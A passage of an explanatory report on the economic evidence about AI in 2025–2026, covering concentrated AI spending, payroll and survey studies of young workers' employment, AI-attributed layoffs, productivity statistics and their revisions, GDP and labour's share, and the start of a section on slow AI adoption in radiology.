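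That figure may come from unusually heavy users, which could reconcile it with the view that AI is spreading at the pace of electricity. Baslandze and colleagues' data support this explanation. In the earlier version of their survey, the median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, but the average was $8.3 million, more than 200 times as much. A gap that large means a small number of firms do nearly all the spending.

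A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. The United States has about 160 million employees. If every employer spent $357 per employee, as the median small firm planned to, AI suppliers would receive about $57 billion a year from American employers. Anthropic alone is now earning at a rate of $68 billion a year. Some of that comes from consumers and other countries, and firms may have raised their budgets since the survey. Even so, customers who spend like the median firm can't be the main source of AI suppliers' revenue.

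Growth can still be important when spending is concentrated. If a few thousand companies have found ways to use AI that are worth millions of dollars a year to each of them, others can copy them, as the start-ups in the last experiment did when researchers showed them examples. But the heavy spenders might be fundamentally different from other companies, for example software companies whose product is what AI writes best. Anthropic's total revenue would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is true.

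The growth has also begun to slow. Revenue rose by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year, but Amodei based his reasoning about economic growth in February on tenfold annual rises.

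## What payroll and government records show about jobs

AI companies' sales show that some customers spend heavily on AI, but not whether those customers now need fewer workers. Payroll and tax records are better evidence on that because they track whom employers pay, and how much, each month. But few of these records include who uses AI, so researchers either link them to surveys or compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little.

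### Comparing changes instead of levels

Both approaches use *difference-in-differences*, the calculation behind the customer-support study described earlier. Suppose accountants who use a chatbot earned $5,000 a month before it came out and earn $5,200 now, while accountants who don't use it went from $4,800 to $4,990. The users now earn $210 more than the others, but $200 of that gap is older than the chatbot. The estimated effect is the difference between the two raises:

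(5,200 − 5,000) − (4,990 − 4,800) = $10 a month

The estimate is wrong if the two groups' pay would have grown differently anyway, for example because people who try new tools early are more ambitious. Researchers check for this by comparing the groups' pay in the months before the tool arrived. If the gap was already growing, the tool probably didn't cause all of the later difference. Even if it wasn't, something else may have changed when the tool arrived.

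AI can also affect the comparison group. If a firm with AI takes customers from a rival without it, and the rival cuts jobs, the comparison will make AI look better for employment than it is. If every employer stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, firms with and without AI will show the same decline, and the estimated effect will be zero.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

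*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on unusually good data about who uses AI. With Statistics Denmark, the researchers surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect heavily, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers then linked each person's answers to government records of their monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

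People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, users' earnings and hours changed no more than other people's. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after the launch. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no difference in pay.

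Employers that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours of work either. The number of young workers has fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Across the 11 occupations, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the decline.

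Workers' tasks changed more than their pay. Among chatbot users whose employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 percent where employers actively supported chatbot use. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of AI, mostly from responding to their students' use of it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Narayanan sees checking and supervision becoming a larger part of work as the core tasks shrink.

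Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of chatbot users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them into better-paid work, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. The 12-point difference probably exaggerates how much chatbots contributed, because the comparison group is all other employed Danes rather than only those who changed occupations without AI.

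The study is strong evidence against large early effects of chatbots on the people and firms that adopted them. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the records end in December 2024, before agents spread widely. The comparison between workplaces is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because 41 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had still used chatbots at work. As Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, it would also miss hiring freezes by employers that only expected AI to replace people.

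### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses far larger records but has no information on which firms use AI. The records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

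They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent:

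shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, in highly exposed occupations as much as in others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment fell among young workers in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the model, but not where they tend to work alongside it. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously hurt the first group of occupations more. But conversation records are a rough guide to what happens in particular occupations, as the comparison of surveys and usage logs showed.

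#### How well the result holds up

The researchers call these findings descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. In a further test, they compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and adjusted for other differences between them. They ran the test on firms that ADP had served since 2018 and again on those it had served since 2021.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (firms since 2018) | Same gap (firms since 2021) |
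|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Adjusting for education makes by far the largest difference. It cuts the gap by half or more, and among firms since 2021 the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, the adjustment properly removes a cause unrelated to AI, but if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates do most of the exposed work.

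Adjusting for conditions inside firms also weakens the result. Earlier versions of the paper emphasized a comparison of young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales. In August 2025, the researchers put the relative decline in the most exposed fifth at about 11 percent. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the same test on current data gives about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. A version with looser rules about which firms to include gives about 7 percent, which is statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimate has stayed between 10 and 12 percent.

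The paper now leads with the 19 percent figure, which includes no such adjustment and so measures something different from the 13 percent figure that the researchers first publicised.

ADP's customers also differ from American employers overall, with more large firms and more exposed jobs. In a national Census Bureau survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs trailed those in the least exposed fifth by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. The decline therefore looks real in much of office work, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

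### Other reasons for weak entry-level hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms put off expanding, and leaving a junior post empty is easier than dismissing someone.

Earlier over-hiring can have the same effect. Suppose a firm needs 100 analysts but built up to 120 during a boom, and 20 leave each year. It can get back to 100 without layoffs by hiring 10 a year instead of 20 for two years. Its hiring halves for reasons unrelated to AI, and if most of its recruits come straight from university, the cut falls almost entirely on young people.

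In that example, though, hiring recovers after two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on their peers early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by November 2022, may have only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 points came later, and the gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

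The interest-rate adjustment in the table offers limited reassurance because it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. It is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those responses came mostly from industries that produce goods.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that he suspects remote work. The New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and a co-author found that remote work largely accounted for the apparent link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues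 applied the same method to ADP's records, they found that AI exposure mattered and remote work did not. Neither result settles the question, because the answer depends so much on the data used.

Young people are also struggling in jobs that AI hardly touches. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen among young workers with and without degrees. Some of the graduates' trouble began before generative AI. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, their advantage over other workers in finding work has been shrinking since the 2010s.

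A general hiring slump could create a gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and need firms to be hiring then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Other studies of hiring are also divided. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar decline in junior employment, as summarised in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Lee Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, found in government records that early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline may have begun earlier, according to a note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

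AI probably explains part of the gap, because the other explanations don't easily explain why the gap has kept growing for so long. But the Danish results are a reason to doubt that AI explains most of it. If AI were directly replacing young workers, their numbers should have fallen fastest at the firms that had adopted it, and the Danish results don't show that pattern.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

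The class of 2026 was the first to look for work after capable AI had become common in offices. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25. These graduates' unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so the researchers compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

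Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who want a job but are not actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

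These results don't contradict the payroll study, because employers can hire far fewer people for some jobs without unemployment rising much. To count as unemployed, a person generally has to be out of work and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is waiting tables counts as employed. One who went back to university to avoid a bad job market drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. In the ADP records, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent, because employment grew in jobs with little exposure to AI.

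The group is also small. Fewer than 10 percent of workers in the ADP sample are aged 22 to 25, and 57 percent of those were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. Their employment has grown 21 points less than that of their peers, which makes the missing jobs equal to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

If two thirds of the people who would have held those jobs found other work or stopped looking, the rest would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate over three and a half years. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide a change of that size.

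Fairlie and Wu's method is better at detecting a sudden change than a gradual one. They compare 2026 with the previous four years, so their baseline partly includes any damage AI had done by 2025. The household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy to track young workers in particular occupations. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI suddenly shut graduates out of work in 2026. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, similarly finds that unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI is rising no faster than in the least exposed.

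### Layoffs that people blame on AI

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people US employers laid off for all reasons in September 2026.

The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It leaves out firms that stop advertising junior jobs or don't replace people who leave, though payroll records suggest most of the adjustment has happened this way. But some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks AI wasn't good enough to do these jobs until December 2025 and has been a convenient scapegoat. Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement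 firm tracks layoffs, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

The monthly numbers are erratic. In May 2026, Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, about 40 percent of that month's total, but in October it recorded only 1,265. AI's abilities did not fall sharply in those five months, so the count must depend heavily on the plans of a few large employers and the reasons they give for them.

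Workers' own accounts suggest a much larger total. A sociologist writing in Fortune (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. That share of the roughly 160 million American employees would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But the figure rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go. A few careless answers can also badly inflate an estimate of something rare. In a Gallup survey, only 1 percent of people who had been laid off named AI or automation as the main reason (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*).

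Goldman has also tried to estimate the job losses that companies don't announce. As of June, it used a model to estimate that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. This is more than twice the rate of announced layoffs, but tiny compared with the 5.4 million people employers hired across the economy in September.

### What each view expects next

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they don't know whether the gap will grow faster, stabilise or reverse. They plan to update their main results every month.

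| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | If change is gradual | If change is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19 percent shortfall in June | It levels off or grows slowly | It grows faster each year |
| Older workers in exposed jobs | No comparable shortfall | They keep their jobs, with different tasks | The shortfall spreads to people in their thirties and forties |
| Layoffs | About 1 percent of jobs a month | They rise mainly in recessions | They rise even while the economy grows |
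| Firms that adopt AI | No effect on employment in Denmark by the end of 2024 | They reorganise work and keep most of their staff | They need far fewer people than other firms |

The shortfall among young workers has been growing by a little over four percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, the latest date for Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Exposed jobs and entry-level white-collar jobs are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests the trend would have to speed up considerably for him to be right.

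The first sign of that may be in the next age group, 26-to-30-year-olds. At firms that ADP has served since 2021, their employment has grown 7 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. At firms it has served since 2018, the gap is 5 points and could be due to chance.

A recession would make this evidence harder to interpret. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace workers in the same pattern, eventually up to 9 percent of them (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They forecast no recession in 2027 and expect the larger effects to come later.

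If they are right, low layoffs today show only that employers have had little reason to find out whether AI can replace people. Layoffs during a recession would not prove the rapid-change view, because employers cut jobs when sales fall, with or without AI. The recovery would be a better test, because firms would have customers again and would have to decide whether to refill the jobs they cut.

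## What national statistics show about productivity and growth

A firm that leaves a job unfilled may produce less. If AI does the work instead, output per hour should rise. The US government publishes this measure, called labour productivity, every quarter for businesses outside farming.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity grew by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's first estimate, released in November, was 2.1 percent. The figures for individual years in this table also come from that release.

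| Period | Growth of US labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s (the computer boom) | roughly 3 percent |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| 2023 | 2.0 percent |
| 2024 | 3.2 percent |
| 2025 | 2.3 percent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |

Productivity growth since 2023 has clearly been faster than in the 2010s, but it matched the pace of the computer boom only in 2024. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for that year's growth, because only a third of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024, and most of them used it lightly. Many more people used AI in 2025, yet productivity grew more slowly.

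Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly rates vary a lot. The previous three were 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 percent.

### The dispute over 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support and payroll studies described earlier, argued in the Financial Times that AI's productivity gains had become visible (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If fewer people than first reported had produced that much, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the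 economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

Five days later, the government reported fourth-quarter GDP growth of 1.4 percent, held down partly by a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) estimated productivity growth for 2025 at only 1.9 percent. On March 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published figures that partly supported both sides. Productivity was 2.2 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024 on average, but 2.8 percent higher in the last quarter than a year earlier. Imas records that the Harvard economist Jason Furman, until then a sceptic, now agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI might be contributing. Less than three weeks later, the Bureau lowered both numbers, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity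 Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

| Estimate of US productivity growth in 2025 | Average of 2025 against average of 2024 | Fourth quarter against fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, February | 2.7 percent | |
| The Economist, February | 1.9 percent | |
| Official, March 5 | 2.2 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Official, March 24 | 2.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Official, November | 2.3 percent | 2.4 percent |

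The latest figure for the year is exactly halfway between the two February estimates. It is good, but too close to the long-run average to count as a take-off.

Productivity can also grow faster without better technology. The Economist points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers produce $60 an hour each and 10 produce $30, for an average of $57. If two of the less productive workers leave, the average rises about 1 percent, to $57.55, even though no remaining worker produces more.

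#### Adjusting for capital and the business cycle

Total factor productivity leaves out gains from extra equipment, but it still rises when people and machines are merely busier. A restaurant that serves 60 dinners instead of 40 with the same cooks and kitchen has become more productive without finding a better way to cook. The data series San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* therefore subtracts an estimate of how hard the economy is using its workers and capital:

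adjusted growth = growth of total factor productivity − growth in utilisation

Over the four quarters to mid-2026, this gives 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 percent, so businesses got more out of their existing methods by using them more intensively, and the methods did not improve.

That estimate dates from August, before the government revised GDP. The revision raised labour productivity growth over the same period by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an update would probably still show almost no improvement. A more serious weakness is that economists can't observe effort directly. The adjusted series falls at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Businesses did not lose know-how that quickly, so the measure must be noisy over short periods.

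The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures, which don't adjust for utilisation, are also evidence against a take-off in 2025. Total factor productivity contributed 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2024 but only 0.8 points in 2025. Capital's contribution fell from 1.1 to 0.9 points.

In May, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate whether the economy had entered a lasting period of fast growth. The estimated probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on adjusted total factor productivity. The economists then ran the model on data ending in 1997, as the computer boom was gathering pace. The results were similarly mixed, with labour productivity again the more encouraging measure. They see this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a weak one because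 they compare the present with a single episode that they already know ended in a boom.

#### The Economist's rough calculation

The Economist tried to estimate AI's contribution directly, by multiplying the increase in working hours that involve generative AI by the gain in efficiency during those hours. The share of hours rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, and a typical gain in real workplaces is 15 to 30 percent. The multiplication gives roughly the range the magazine published, 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points:

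(5.7 − 4.1) × 0.15 = 0.24
(5.7 − 4.1) × 0.30 = 0.48

The Economist calls this calculation "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. That is right for chatbots, but counting working hours leaves out much of what agents do, so the calculation will become less reliable as an upper limit.

Even half a point from AI would be only about a fifth of productivity growth in 2025, but it would be more than half of the 0.8-point improvement on the average for 2007 to 2019. Other estimates are no more precise. Imas cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI added 0.01 points to total factor productivity growth in 2025, and a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent in total since ChatGPT's release. The St. Louis Fed estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved, which METR's experiment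 with programmers gave good reason to distrust.

### How far the figures move

The Bureau publishes its first estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, when much of the output data is missing, and revises it twice over the next three months. About 80 percent of the time, the third estimate is between 1.1 points lower and 1.4 points higher than the first.

Larger revisions to estimates of productivity growth come later. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tracks the estimates for every quarter from 2000 to 2015. The average revision, up or down, was 0.86 percentage points by the third estimate and 1.64 points after five years. The five-year figure is not much less than a normal year's growth. Most of the revision came from new figures for output rather than hours.

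Estimates for recent quarters have been revised just as much. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.3 percent, but by November it had raised this to 1.4 percent. It cut its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8 percent to 1.8 and then to 1.2. Changes over a full year are steadier, because statisticians express quarterly growth at an annual rate, which multiplies any error by about four.

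The most dramatic number in the December release, a 5.0 percent rise in productivity over the year among corporations outside finance, calls for particular caution. That is twice the growth rate for nonfarm business as a whole, and these corporations produce about two thirds of that sector's output. If both figures were right, productivity in the remaining third would have fallen by nearly 3 percent, which is hard to believe. Statisticians calculate the corporations' output from costs and incomes but use another method for the whole sector, and the two methods probably give different results. In November, the Bureau cut its estimate of these corporations' productivity growth in 2025 from 2.9 to 2.1 percent.

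### The productivity J-curve

Optimists explain weak productivity figures with an argument that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. Firms pay for this work immediately, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms invest and rises when the investment pays off, tracing a J.

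Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the firm's work around AI instead of doing their usual jobs. They then return to those jobs, and everyone is 15 percent more productive.

| Year | Measured output per employee | With the redesign counted as output | Measured output per employee if the redesign fails |
|---|---|---|---|
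| Before | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | $115,000 | $115,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, official statistics first understate productivity growth and then overstate it. They record a 10 percent fall when the firm was as productive as ever, and then a 28 percent rise when the true gain was 15 percent. The figures for years 1 and 2 are the same whether the redesign succeeds or fails, so weak productivity fits both the claim that large gains are coming and the claim that the gains are small.

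The effect can be large over decades. Imas reports the paper's estimate that counting hidden investment related to computers and software would put the level of US total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure.

Hidden investment slows measured growth only while it is increasing, so it is less useful for explaining weak growth in any particular year. If American employers moved 1 percent of all working time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, into redesigning work, measured growth would be about one percentage point lower that year. If they kept up the same effort afterwards, measured output would stay 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been but grow at its normal rate.

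The J-curve is also in tension with the evidence on how companies use AI. Most have bought subscriptions and changed little else, and The Economist concludes that reorganisation "has barely begun". If so, there isn't much hidden investment yet, most of the dip should be still to come, and Brynjolfsson's harvest would have come before most firms had made the investment. He does describe a small group of "power users" who have automated whole processes with agents, but they would have to be extraordinarily productive to raise the national figures by themselves.

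The idea that AI raises productivity only with complementary investment has better support. Imas summarises a study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, and that each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain. Most of the data come from before generative AI was common in offices, so the 4 percent may not apply to chatbots.

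#### What would tell the two explanations apart

If large gains from AI are coming, they should appear first in industries that reorganised early. Much of the productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to transform logistics and stock control. So far, no industry has made an obviously comparable change with AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, sees a large contribution from AI in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. But those industries also build and sell AI, so they are a poor guide to other industries. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

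If the gains from AI are large, adjusted total factor productivity should also pick up, and growth should stay high after spending on data centres levels off. If the gains are small, productivity will still be growing at about 2 percent a year after companies finish training their staff and redesigning their procedures. If revisions take as long as they did for 2000 to 2015, the figures for 2026 won't settle until about 2031.

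### Building AI and using it

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. Axios reported that the upward revision reflected business investment in the AI build-out as well as consumer spending. GDP rises when companies build data centres, whether or not anyone benefits from them yet, so the growth rate alone is weak evidence for the rapid-change view.

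Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the US, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports because another country produced them, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company builds an identical centre the next year, the spending adds nothing to GDP growth. If it builds nothing in the third year, GDP falls by $4 billion, even though both centres may be running at full capacity.

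Growth from using AI does not depend on further construction. An insurer that settles more claims with the same staff adds to output every year it keeps doing so. Construction can therefore make AI's effect look dramatic before much has changed in ordinary workplaces, and AI could look like a failure if construction ends just as people are learning to use it.

Data-centre construction has probably been a large part of recent growth. The Economist cites Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The economy could still have grown without AI, because some of the workers, electricity and credit that went into data centres would have gone to other projects. Such estimates can also be too high if they don't subtract imported equipment.

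Building AI infrastructure also affects the productivity figures. The Bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because of the same upward revision to output. Some of that growth, the fastest in six years, therefore probably came from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. The St. Louis Fed (2026) notes that the effect of data centres on total factor productivity is uncertain because it depends on whether output rises by more than the added capital would explain.

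### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers, a larger share of the country's income should go to the owners of businesses and machines, and a smaller share to workers. The shares have moved in that direction. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in producing GDP, in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year that this share is below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed, fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

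Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) links the two trends in its title. Pay per hour rose by 4.2 percent over the year, which is faster than productivity, but it bought only 0.7 percent more once consumer prices are taken into account. Prices also matter for labour's share:

change in labour's share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour − growth of the prices businesses charge

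With business prices up about 4 percent, the change is 4.2 − 2.4 − 4 = −2.2 percent, so a share of 54 percent would fall by a little over one percentage point.

Much of that fall seems to come from inflation. Business prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and wages usually take time to catch up. In 2024, when productivity grew much faster but prices rose by only about 2 percent, the same formula gives almost no change in labour's share.

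AI could still be contributing to the recent fall in labour's share of income, for example by weakening young workers' bargaining power or raising chip makers' profits. But the share has been drifting down since about 2000, and economists also blame the growing power of large firms, competition from imports and the decline of unions. The recent fall is also far smaller than the 15-point drop by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

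### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most things at the price people pay for them, so it largely misses what they get free. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $200 for, GDP falls by $200 even though that person is better off.

Changes in quality are also hard to measure. If the model behind a $20-a-month subscription becomes much more capable, real output should rise, but the statistics will capture this only if statisticians can measure the improvement. Publishing illustrates the difficulty. Imas describes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The 1,000 best-performing new books each month in a typical category were better than before, but the top 100 were not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise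 consumer surplus (the value readers get beyond what they pay) by 25 to 50 percent, a gain that sales figures alone would not show.

Statisticians mainly estimate the output of government and most non-profit organisations from inputs such as staff pay. If a state school used AI to teach children twice as much with the same teachers, its measured output would hardly change. The productivity figures exclude these organisations and cover only about three quarters of GDP.

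A rough calculation suggests that the benefit GDP misses from free chatbots is not dramatic. About 125 million American adults under 65 use generative AI. If it were worth $20 a month more to each of them than they pay, the missing benefit would be $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of a $30 trillion economy. At $100 a month it would be 0.5 percent, and that gain would have built up over the four years since ChatGPT's release. GDP could be missing much more of the value of new knowledge. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to GDP until somebody used it to make something people will buy.

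## Slow adoption in radiology, prescribing and driving

National statistics combine fields that AI is changing quickly with fields it has hardly touched, so they can't show what holds adoption back. Reading medical scans, prescribing drugs and driving are useful cases because AI can already do at least part of each job, but mistakes can cause serious harm and the rules are strict.

### Radiology since 2016

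In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." In a longer version of the remark, quoted in Narayanan's slides on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than them within five years.

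Radiology looked like an easy target for AI because the images are digital and researchers can check a program's answers against known diagnoses. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could run on one consumer graphics card. Mousa reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. IntuitionLabs gives a newer count of over 1,100, about three quarters of all AI medical devices the agency has authorised.

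American radiologists are nevertheless in great demand. In 2025 training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts, 4 percent more than the year before, and the share of radiology jobs that were vacant was also at a record high. Average pay was $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015, or about 9 percent after inflation.

Far fewer radiologists use AI than the number of approved tools might suggest. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent used any AI, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still put the share at roughly half in 2026, though the later figure may repeat the earlier one. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had started testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

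#### The Swedish mammography trial

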